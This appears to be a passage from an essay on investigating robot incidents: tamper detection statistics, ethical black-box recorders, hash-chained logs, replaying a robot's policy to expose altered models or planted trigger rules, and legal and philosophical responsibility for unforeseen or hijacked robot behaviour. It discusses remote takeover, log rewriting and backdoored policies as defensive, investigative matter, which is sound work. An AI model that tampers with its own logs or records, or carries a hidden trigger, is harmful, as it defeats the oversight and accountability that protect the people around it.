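| Remote control by staff | Commands came from a controller that belongs to the shop |
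| Takeover by an outsider | Commands came from an unknown device or account |
| Altered software or settings | The software differs from the maker's version, or a setting changed and no one at the shop changed it |

Balance recovery fits the video poorly, because a robot pushed backwards normally has to step backwards to catch itself, and Syoma moved forwards for several seconds. A delay of a second or more would also be evidence against balance recovery, because a humanoid with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor that starts to topple from 1 degree off balance will be leaning by about 21 degrees one second later. Mint reports that the robot moved "almost immediately", but Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) reports that it reacted a few seconds later. Anyone with the original file could measure the delay by counting frames.

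Remote control by staff and takeover by an outsider would look identical on video, because the robot receives the same commands in both cases. Only a record of who sent the commands could show which had happened.

The scene seems most likely to have been staged, though it is unclear whether the robot was controlled remotely or ran a stored routine. The shop often uses Syoma in its advertising, including in a video series called "Syoma goes on a date", according to Aktuálně.cz. iXBT's *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (2026) notes that a woman behind the counter hardly reacts. An employee also appears to touch the robot's back just before it moves, according to Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*. None of this is conclusive, but there is no comparable evidence for tampering.

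OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes an unexpected attack as fact, although the incident may have been an advertisement. Someone who used such entries to estimate how often robots malfunction might count an advertisement as a malfunction.

### Why unpredictability helps the guilty

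Tampering is harder to notice in an unpredictable robot. If a robot has never kicked anyone in a million hours of operation, a single kick is a good reason to suspect tampering, but the same kick is very weak evidence of it if the robot often flails when somebody bumps into it.

It also makes tampering easier to deny. The excuse offered after the Cologne assault, an accidental bump, is believable only if the robot might bump into people by accident. A maker can use the opposite excuse and blame an unknown hacker for the failures of a badly designed product.

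An ordinary programming mistake can make a robot hurt somebody badly, so the severity of the harm isn't enough to tell a malfunction from an attack. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) found that the bug symptoms specific to AI-driven robots involve severe functional failures and physical hazards.

An invented example shows how hard it is to identify tampering when innocent oddities are common. Suppose a company collects reports of odd events from its household robots, and tampering causes one in 1,000 of them. An automatic check flags 95 per cent of the tampered events and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 odd events, 100 involve tampering, and the check flags 95 of these. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent events. The share of flagged events that involve tampering is therefore

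95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

It is easy to confuse this figure with the 95 per cent. The check catches nearly all tampering, but nearly all its alarms are false, because there are so many more innocent events for it to get wrong. Some improvements help far more than others:

| Change to the invented example | Share of flagged events that involve tampering |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% |
| The check catches all tampering | 2.0% |
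| The robots produce a tenth as many innocent odd events | 16% |
| The check flags only 0.1% of innocent events | 49% |

Catching the last few attacks has almost no effect on the chance that an alarm is real. Making the robots more predictable raises that chance considerably, even if the check stays the same. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises it most, though about half the alarms are still false. An alarm with those odds is a good reason to take a robot out of service and preserve its records, but not to accuse anyone.

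To flag so few innocent events, the company needs a well-characterised baseline, meaning it knows in detail how its robots behave when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose it knows that a robot drops one glass in 200. If the robot then drops 15 glasses out of 1,000 instead of about five, something has probably changed, since chance alone would produce that many drops in fewer than one in 4,000 such batches. If the company knows only that the normal rate is between one in 500 and one in 50, 15 drops are within the expected range.

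If a robot's behaviour is statistically predictable, departures from its baseline help to reveal tampering, even when nobody can predict which glass it will drop. But a departure is evidence only of a change, which may be a worn gripper or a new washing-up liquid. After a software update, the company also has to establish a new baseline, so odd events in the following weeks are especially hard to interpret.

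### What an investigator needs

After an alarm, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened. If a kitchen robot pours boiling water over someone's hand, she needs to know what its sensors measured, what its policy commanded and what its motors did. If the motors didn't follow the command, she can look for a mechanical fault. If they did, she needs the policy version, the robot's settings at the time, and a list of every remote session, including the device and account that opened it.

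Engineers want many of the same records as someone investigating a suspected attack. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging sensor data, ideally without loss, along with the robot's configuration and the variables in its control software. These records help engineers find out after a run why a robot fell over. An investigator also has to find out who was connected at the time.

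How much an investigator can conclude depends on what she can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes investigators who have a model's parameters and training data, those who have only the records of its use, and those who can only observe its inputs and outputs. In Syoma's case, these might be the maker, the shop and a police officer with the video. The maker could examine the policy for signs of a backdoor, but it may also have the most to lose from what it finds.

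Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. The staff in Saratov were right to switch the robot off, but this may have erased whatever existed only in its working memory. A robot should therefore save its records continuously, before anyone knows they will matter.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. They chose the word "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put robots among people without one. The recorder stores sensor data, commands to the motors, actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

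*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard, version 0.1, for a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries when its memory is full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compares such a recorder with aircraft recorders, which typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders, which may keep as little as 30 seconds. Recordings of either length would be enough to investigate most collisions, but they wouldn't help much if somebody had altered a setting three weeks before the accident.

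The draft suits accidents better than attacks in other ways too. It makes most of the useful information optional, including motor commands, camera images and reasons for decisions. It has no standard field for the sender of a remote command, although makers may add their own fields. Each record carries a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but a forger could compute a new one after altering the record.

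*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of such a recorder in a staged accident in February 2024. A volunteer wearing powered arm supports played Paul, a warehouse worker who scuffles with a colleague. The colleague falls and hurts his back, and Paul carries on lifting alone until a box hits him in the face. Two volunteer investigators, who didn't know the script, interviewed the witnesses and examined the recorder's data.

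They explained Paul's own accident with high confidence, because all the measurements had dropped to zero when the exoskeleton lost power. They could not determine whether he had pushed his colleague. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had kept the recorder from saving the muscle sensor readings. The recorder also took measurements only once a second, so it had only about a one in three chance of catching an arm that shot out and returned within a third of a second.

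The script required the researchers to disconnect the power. The zeros showed that the power had gone, but an investigator could not have told from them whether a cable had come loose or someone had pulled it out.

No formal standard seems to have followed the 2022 draft, though related proposals have continued to appear. *AUDITA* (2026) presents its system as a successor to the ethical black box for settings with several parties. The system aims to attribute causes as well as record events. This would be useful to insurers, but the attributions would only be as reliable as the records they are based on.

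### Logs that an intruder cannot quietly rewrite

Someone who takes over a robot may be able to rewrite its log as well. Engineers can make this detectable by linking the entries with the kind of fingerprint that makers use to sign updates. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the entries and H computes the fingerprint, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If an intruder deletes his login from entry 40, the fingerprint of entry 40 changes, and so does every later one.

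In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) tested a chain of this kind on 103 simulated episodes of a Unitree G1. The program detected all 412 corruptions Li introduced, and the log used only 1.72 per cent more storage than an ordinary one. But as Li acknowledges, an attacker who can replace the whole log can compute a new, consistent chain. To detect this, somebody outside the robot has to keep a trusted copy of at least the latest fingerprint.

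An outside log notary need not use much storage. The one described in *Accountability of Things* (2023) stores about 8 kilobytes an hour for each device, or roughly 70 megabytes a year. It holds only the information needed to detect changes, so it doesn't have to receive images from inside a home.

The choice of notary matters because the operator may be a suspect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticises cloud logs that require trust in their operator, which fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. If the company that runs a robot also keeps the only trusted fingerprint of its log, it can rewrite both the log and the fingerprint. An insurer or a public body would be a better notary.

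Chaining log entries cannot guarantee that a robot's log is accurate after an intruder takes control. The method in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) authenticates entries only until malicious code gains full rights. The earlier entries are still valuable, because an intruder has to get in before he can falsify anything, and his login may be among the last entries that can be trusted. Logs can also expose unnoticed tampering. In a demonstration in *CAI* (2025), a mobile robot's logs revealed that somebody had disabled its protective stop zones.

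### Privacy and the right to delete

Investigators can use a recorder to explain an accident in a bathroom only if the device recorded something there. The 2022 draft allows sound clips and camera images, and a family may reasonably prefer an unexplained accident to a permanent video record of its home life. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed privacy and the frequency and duration of recording among the open questions about the ethical black box.

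One compromise is to keep recordings only briefly unless there is an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep full activity logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. This works when the harm is obvious, as with a burn or a broken window, but a family may discover silent spying only after the recordings have been deleted.

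*NovaFabric* (2026) addresses the conflict between a right to erasure and a record that nobody can alter. It aims to let people remove data while others can still verify the rest. For a robot, the chain could contain fingerprints of the video instead of the video itself, so the owner could delete a video without breaking the chain. But an owner who had steered the robot into a neighbour could use that right to destroy evidence. He should therefore probably not be able to delete the list of remote sessions, which is much less intimate than video.

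### An identity code for every humanoid

Investigators also need to know which machine they are dealing with. In May 2026 China introduced an identity scheme for humanoid robots, led by a standards body under its industry ministry. Each robot receives a 29-digit code, according to *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua. Two digits identify the country, four the company, six the model and 17 the individual machine. Companies must register every humanoid they sell or deploy in China, and over 100 had already issued codes to more than 28,000 robots when the article was published.

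According to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026), Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, gave accidents as a reason for the scheme, saying that without a trustworthy, real-time chain of data it is hard to tell whether a user mishandled a robot or the product was defective. The standard also requires service companies to relink the code to the robot and retest it after replacing key parts. Stored data must be erased before recycling, which protects the owner's privacy but could destroy evidence if an injury comes to light late.

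The code would have shown whether the robot in Urumqi was a G1, but not who made it kick. None of the code's four parts identifies the software, so a robot keeps the same code when an update replaces its policy. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* claims that the system also logs joint wear, battery status and AI training history in real time. Xinhua's two reports don't mention this. If it is true, the scheme would be more useful to investigators but also more intrusive.

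### Replaying the decision

An investigator with good records can try to repeat the robot's decision. Li's program reproduced the final state exactly in all 103 episodes by applying recorded changes to a description of the robot's world, without running the policy. An investigator could learn from such a replay what the robot's software had registered before the robot acted, but not whether the policy would choose the same action again.

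To test that, she has to feed the recorded inputs into the policy itself. It is best to do this twice, once with a copy of the model from the robot and once with the maker's archived copy of the same version:

| Model from the robot | Maker's archived copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the action | Repeats it | Unforeseen behaviour, false inputs, or a hidden rule in the maker's own version |
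| Repeats the action | Does not | Somebody or something changed the model on this robot |
| Does not | Does not | The cause lay elsewhere, such as a remote command or a faulty motor |
| Does not | Repeats it | The versions differ, or the robot's model changed after the event |

If a policy uses random numbers to generate movements, even an unaltered copy may act differently each time, so the investigator has to repeat the replay. If the archived copy produces the kick in none of 300 attempts and the robot's copy produces it in 120, alteration is by far the better explanation. If neither copy produces it in 300 attempts, the kick may still have been a rare action by an unaltered policy, since a large fleet will occasionally do things that a policy does only once in 1,000 attempts.

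Sometimes the version of the model that an investigator needs to test no longer exists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider's unannounced updates can make past behaviour impossible to reproduce, and they treat proving which version was running as an unsolved problem for investigators without inside access. A robot whose planner runs on a rented server is especially exposed to this problem, because its maker can preserve every parameter on the robot and still be unable to repeat the decision.

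If both copies repeat the action, the investigator must still tell an accidental error from a planted rule. She can look for a trick in the recorded images, such as a printed sign, or change one detail at a time to find what triggers the action. To find out how the rule got into the model, she would need the training data and a record of who supplied it, and often only the maker has these.

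## Who is responsible for behaviour nobody foresaw

Suppose a robot hurts someone, and an investigator with perfect records finds that nobody tampered with the robot and no part of it broke. Its policy produced an action that no designer had anticipated. The investigator can use the records to explain the injury, but not to settle who should answer for it.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that in a growing number of cases nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. He imagined, for example, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog, that could improve its own way of walking. By experimenting, the dog finds that its battery lasts longer when it gallops. As it runs around the flat, it collides with a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

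### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
2. Because they cannot predict what it will do, they lack sufficient control over it.
3. A person is responsible for something only if he has sufficient control over it.
4. Therefore, neither the makers nor the users are responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias assumes that nobody else could be responsible, so the conclusion leaves a responsibility gap. He defines control as knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that lists what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. A manual can't list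 what a robot dog has yet to learn, so on this account the maker loses control without passing it to the user.

Matthias accepted that some harms have no culprit. He wrote that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He should have said more about why the robot dog is different.

### Foreseeing the collision but not the gallop

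The makers could not predict that the robot dog would gallop, but they knew that a machine running around a flat may run into a child, and that one able to change its own gait may get faster. They could have limited its speed without ever thinking of galloping. For a 2-kilogram dog, lowering the limit from 2 metres per second to 0.5 reduces its maximum kinetic energy from 4 joules to 0.25.

Statistical predictions can help to decide who is responsible, though Matthias rejected them in a footnote. He argued that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. But suppose a company sells 10,000 robot dogs, and its tests indicate that each has a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child in a year. The company should expect about ten injuries a year, so it can hardly claim that they were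 unforeseen, even though it can't know which children the dogs will hurt.

Foreseeability is too weak a test if a vague prediction can satisfy it, since every maker can foresee that its robot may cause harm. A better test is whether the prediction was specific enough to guide the design. Designers who predict that a robot may hit a child at speed can limit its speed, but a general prediction of harm gives them nothing to act on, except perhaps by not selling the robot.

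Foreseeing a harm is also not enough to make someone responsible for it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, give the example of a traveller who knows he might be mugged on holiday, takes due care and is mugged anyway. They are right that he isn't responsible. But he risked only himself, and the mugger is to blame. A company that sells a fast robot to families puts other people's children at risk, so it needs a better justification than the traveller does.

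### Control over the risk

Designers can limit a robot's behaviour without predicting it. Neither the maker of the robot dog nor the parents control the gallop itself, but both can affect how likely it is to hurt someone. The maker decides whether to sell the dog, whether it keeps learning in customers' homes and how fast its motors can turn. After the first injury, the maker can recall the dogs or send out an update. The parents have less control, but they can keep the dog out of the nursery.

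Matthias partly concedes this, allowing that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. But he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. More generally, he thinks society cannot do without learning machines. That is plausible for another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, but hard to believe about a toy dog. A maker that could have sold a dog with a fixed gait accepted the extra risk to get a more appealing toy.

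His argument is also weaker for robots that stop learning before delivery. Their designers may still be unable to predict individual actions, but they can test the same policy they sell.

These replies do not settle every case. A robot that was reasonable to sell, with sensible limits and thorough tests, may still injure someone in a way that nobody could reasonably have prevented. A recall can then protect other children, but not the person already injured.

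### Answering for what one did not control

Marino and Tamburrini reject the principle that responsibility always requires control. They point out that parents are sometimes responsible for damage their children do, as pet owners are for their animals and factory owners for their workers. Producers are responsible for their goods on even less direct grounds, which Marino and Tamburrini summarise with the Latin maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, roughly "whoever takes the benefits takes the burdens".

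Producers are a better example of responsibility without fault than parents are. Marino and Tamburrini describe parents who fail to provide adequate education, care and supervision, and such parents had some control and neglected to use it. Profit, however, can be a reason to make a company pay even if it made no mistake.

This is strict liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm whether or not anyone proves fault. Suppose each of the ten yearly injuries costs €20,000 to put right. A company that has to pay for them loses €200,000 a year, or €20 for each dog. A speed limiter that costs €5 a dog and prevents eight of the ten injuries would save the company €16 a dog in the first year alone. The company then has a reason to fit the limiter even if nobody could prove that leaving it out was careless. But if families receive only €2,000 for each injury, the saving falls to €1.60 a dog, and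 the company has a reason to leave the limiter out. Strict liability gives the right incentive only if the payments roughly match the harm.

When no one seems responsible for a harm, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes allocating responsibility according to people's control over the harm's preconditions and the personal benefit they expected. Both criteria point mainly to the dog's maker, which chose to let it learn and expected to profit from it.

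### Why paying does not settle blame

Defenders of the gap can accept all of this and reply that it misses the point. A company that pays under strict liability has not admitted wrongdoing, and the child's parents can't tell from the payment whether anybody did wrong. Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that the alleged gap concerns moral responsibility only. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which made his conclusion look more sweeping than it was.

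Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that when a machine does harm, people want above all to blame someone. If nobody deserves the blame, there is what philosophers call a "retribution gap". One proposed remedy is for a person in high office, such as a general, to accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating, and that description seems fair.

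Their own solution has a similar problem. They argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so a user who sends it out lends it his right and accepts blame for what it does. They hope this will make people use machines responsibly and indirectly push companies to make safer ones. But in the robot dog case, it would mean blaming the parents, who know least about how the dog learns and whose own child may be the one it injured.

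A wish to blame somebody is weak evidence that somebody deserves it. After a fatal lightning strike, a grieving family may want someone to blame, and there may be no one. *Engineering Responsibility in the Age of AI* acknowledges the comparison but argues that harm from autonomous systems differs from natural disasters, because we have the intuition that someone should be responsible for it. We obviously have that intuition because people build robots, unlike lightning. The intuition is therefore about the builders, and we can ask whether they acted reasonably.

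If it was unreasonable to sell the robot dog without a speed limit, the people who decided to do so deserve blame, and there is no responsibility gap. If the maker and the parents took all reasonable care, nobody deserves blame, and the injury is an accident like the loss of the Mars vehicle. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to treating such cases as accidents. They compare the machine with an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average but still gets no "moral discount" when he does wrong. However, the employee is to blame because he did wrong, and a robot dog cannot do wrong in that sense. A low accident rate can be part of the evidence that nobody did wrong, though it would not excuse anyone who did.

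### A gap that people choose

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that the nature of a machine cannot create a responsibility gap. For a gap to exist, people would have to decide to release machines that nobody can understand or control, and also decide to accept that nobody answers for them. The first decision does not require the second. For example, a society could permit learning robot dogs and still require the maker to account for every injury.

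Johnson also denies that technology develops along a fixed path. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and customers all influence which machines get built, so a robot that nobody can control would result from their choices. She worries that talk of an inevitable gap makes people comfortable with such machines and distracts them from designing better ones.

Johnson's argument is convincing about the duty to account for an injury, because people can create such a duty by agreement, but it is less convincing about blame. A town could agree to blame the postman for every robot accident, but this would not make him guilty. Matthias claimed that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control, and Johnson's argument does not show otherwise. It does draw attention to the decision to release the robot, which people did control and may deserve blame for.

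### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, people often blame someone long before anyone has established who had control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

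One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and were misled because that tank stayed full. Elish doesn't deny that they made mistakes, but she objects that public attention focused on them and mostly passed over the people who had designed the control room and neglected maintenance.

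In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

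The museum in Xiangyang where a Unitree robot knocked out a girl's teeth likewise said that the operator had "misoperated" the machine. Even if that is true, whoever approved the robot for use near children may share responsibility, because it can kick a child in the face after one misjudged distance.

Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame, partly, she suggests, because investigators had been working for months before the accidents became widely known. Her few cases don't establish how often operators take unfair blame, but they are a good reason to find out what happened before deciding whom to blame.

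### Nobody to ask, or too many people

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no philosophical consensus on any solution to the moral gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign to people and the amount someone should bear according to strong intuitions. On this definition, someone can deny a gap either by finding more responsibility or by showing that the intuitions are too demanding.

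*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the best recent argument that a responsibility gap exists, because it considers autonomous systems that may have no human operator rather than a toy with a famous manufacturer. It warns that responsibility for such systems may become too diffuse to matter. Suppose a delivery robot is still driving around a city after its owner has gone bankrupt. Its software came from three suppliers, two of which no longer exist, and a stranger has since modified it. If the robot hits a cyclist, there may be nobody who can explain the accident or be made to pay for it.

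The paper proposes ways to hold the AI itself to account, or an associated entity such as its owner "if one can be found". But the case is hard precisely when nobody can find the owner. A city could instead require robots to carry prepaid insurance, which would at least compensate the cyclist. The gap in accountability is real, but unpredictability isn't its main cause, since an abandoned robot on a fixed, fully predictable route would leave the cyclist in the same position.

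*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about accountability in groups of people and AI agents. The conceptual foundations of its axioms come from the existing philosophical literature, so someone who rejects those foundations can accept that the proof is valid and still deny that there is an accountability gap.

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2025) is the fullest recent denial that harm from AI leaves too few people responsible. He argues that it leaves too many. He uses "responsibility" to mean having to answer for one's conduct, which he separates from blame. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

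Kiener illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, and perhaps an apology. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but don't, the reason remains, and you should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Likewise, the driver, having failed to prevent the death, should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

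He then applies the idea to a driverless car. Carol designs software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable for it. They would still be answerable if testers and regulators were also involved.

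Llorca Albareda (2025) similarly argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap reduces to familiar problems about collective agency and "many hands". In a "many hands" problem, so many people contribute that it is hard to assign responsibility to any of them.

Kiener acknowledges that when many people are responsible, it is impractical to make them all answer and unjust to single out a few. This dilemma seems manageable, since he also allows that those who contributed more may have to answer first. The family could start with the company that sold the robot, which knows its suppliers.

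A defender of the gap will say that Kiener has changed the subject from blame to explanation. He replies that once a fair system makes people answer, it is unclear why we would still need blame, unless their answers reveal fault. This seems right for people who took all reasonable care, but it depends heavily on the quality of the answers. The lorry driver can say that he did his best, and people understand him because everyone knows what careful driving involves. The parents learn almost nothing if a robot maker says the same. To answer adequately, the company would also have to explain how it tested the robot, which limits it set and what it knew about earlier accidents.

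### What a gap would affect

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability is blameworthiness, the two kinds of accountability concern explaining oneself, and active responsibility looks ahead to preventing harm. The list leaves out compensation, which matters a good deal to an injured child's family. For robots, it is useful to separate four things:

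| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Could unforeseen behaviour leave nobody to bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Someone acted wrongly or carelessly | Yes, if everyone took reasonable care |
| Duty to explain | Someone contributed and had a duty to guard against such harm | No, though missing records may make the answer poor |
| Duty to compensate | A rule that says who pays | Only if there is no such rule |
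| Duty to prevent recurrence | Someone can change, restrict or withdraw the robot | No, as long as such a person exists |

Unforeseen behaviour therefore weakens the case for blame far more than the case for the other three. Philosophy News reports a related view from the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, who holds that moral judgment should be milder when a company could not have foreseen a harm. In Koehn's view, the company's responsibility then shifts to putting things right, communicating openly, compensating fairly and making a recurrence less likely.

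A maker can also become blameworthy soon after an accident it did not foresee. When the first robot dog gallops into a child, the maker may truthfully say that it had never considered galloping, but it can no longer say so once it has investigated. If it leaves the other 9,999 dogs unchanged and another child is hurt a month later, it is to blame for that injury, even though the dogs are no more predictable than before. A company could try to avoid blame by not investigating, but refusing to find out why its robot hurt a child is itself blameworthy.

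### When somebody tampered with the robot

If a stranger takes over the robot dog through its wireless link and drives it into the child, he is to blame even by Matthias's standard, because he intended the injury and controlled the dog. Malicious alteration therefore closes the gap in blame, but it does much less to settle the other kinds of responsibility. The police may never find the stranger, he may have no money to compensate the child, and the maker still has to repair the other dogs.

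A hacker's guilt doesn't excuse the robot's maker. Kiener cites the philosopher Zimmerman, who argues that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are also responsible. If a locksmith sells a thousand locks that all open with the same key, he is to blame for the locks even though a burglar who uses that key is to blame for the burglary. Unitree's robots had much the same defect in 2025, because they all encrypted their Bluetooth messages with one secret key. A competent engineer could have foreseen that someone would misuse this, even without knowing who or when.

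The weakness must also have contributed to the harm. In another of Kiener's examples, Dan's settings make the car accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if Dan's settings had not. Only Dan has to answer for the crash, because the fault in Carol's system had no effect. By the same reasoning, a robot maker is not responsible for a takeover merely because its Bluetooth link was insecure, if the intruder got in with a password stolen elsewhere. It may still deserve criticism for the insecure link. Ecovacs suggested that the intruder in Daniel Swenson's vacuum used a stolen password. Even if that is true, the company shares responsibility for what the intruder did if he also exploited the faulty PIN check.

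A maker that took reasonable care may still face an attack that no one in the field foresaw. The maker then owes the victim an explanation, and perhaps compensation, but the blame belongs to the attacker alone. Once someone publishes the method, the maker can't excuse the next such attack as unforeseen.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't foresee the harm either. A prankster might alter the robot dog's settings to make it bark all night, but the change might also make it gallop and injure a child. Neither he nor the maker would have foreseen the injury. But the maker can argue that it had good reasons to build the dog and built it carefully, while the prankster had no right to alter it.

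## What the law says about unforeseen and tampered behaviour

Suppose a care home in Germany buys a robot in February 2027 to carry trays and laundry. The maker, based outside the European Union, sells it as a general helper, not a medical device, which would have to meet further rules. The robot keeps learning from the staff, who often correct it for being slow at mealtimes. By autumn it has learned to cut across corners at speed, and it knocks down a resident, Mrs Weber, who breaks her hip. Her losses come to €40,000.

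In a second version of the case, the robot hits her because an intruder drives it into her, not because it learned to hurry. The intruder takes control through a flaw that the maker knew about but had not fixed.

In both versions, Mrs Weber's main route to compensation is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It imposes strict liability on manufacturers for injuries caused by defective products, and counts software as a product. She has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

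### The robot that learned to hurry

Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that a maker who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" when that behaviour causes harm.

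The articles don't make the maker liable for every harmful thing a robot learns, although this recital would if read alone. Learning is only one of the circumstances a court considers, and Mrs Weber still has to establish a defect. If she had stepped backwards into a robot that was creeping along the wall, it would be hard to call the robot defective merely because it had learned the route. But a robot that learns to speed round blind corners in a building full of frail people is surely less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

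According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual. Matthias thought that makers of learning machines lose control because they cannot write a complete manual, but under the directive even a complete manual would not transfer the risk to the care home.

Several companies may owe Mrs Weber the same €40,000:

| Possible payer | When it is liable under the directive |
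|---|---|
| Maker of the robot | If the robot was defective |
| Supplier of the learned policy | If the policy was defective and made the robot defective |
| Importer, or the maker's authorised representative in the EU | If the robot was defective and its maker is outside the EU |
| Distributor | If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |
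| Care home | Only if it substantially modified the robot and then put it into service |

She can claim the whole sum from any liable company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves. The care home may also owe her compensation under ordinary national law, for instance if staff saw the robot racing about and did nothing. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds their software into a robot it sells is liable for the software's defects.

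The manufacturer's most natural defence is that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The directive generally allows this defence, but not when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The recitals specifically mention machine-learning algorithms. Since nearly every manufacturer of a learning robot can update it, few will be able to use this defence.

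Learning can also restart the time limit for claims. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but a new period begins after a "substantial modification", which under the recitals can include continuous learning. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a change counts only if it increases or alters the hazard and the maker did not foresee it in its first risk assessment. A maker that wrote "may learn to move faster" in that assessment could therefore argue that no new period began, although the same sentence would help Mrs Weber show that the maker knew of the danger.

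### When nobody could have discovered the defect

The directive also has a state-of-the-art defence, or development risk defence. The maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a maker can't rely on its own ignorance. The relevant time includes the period when the robot was within the maker's control.

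This defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, so the maker cannot rely on the fact that nobody could have predicted the collision with Mrs Weber. The defect is that corrections from hurried staff can raise the robot's speed near people without limit. An engineer could have discovered this by correcting a test robot for slowness fifty times and measuring its speed.

An English judgment on the older European rules, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), supports this reading. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but had no test to find the infected bags. The High Court rejected the state-of-the-art defence because the risk itself was known. In the terms used for robots, the suppliers had statistical but not individual predictability, and that was enough to make them liable. The judgment does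 not bind a German court, but under its reasoning the defence would cover only kinds of behaviour that nobody in the field knew could occur.

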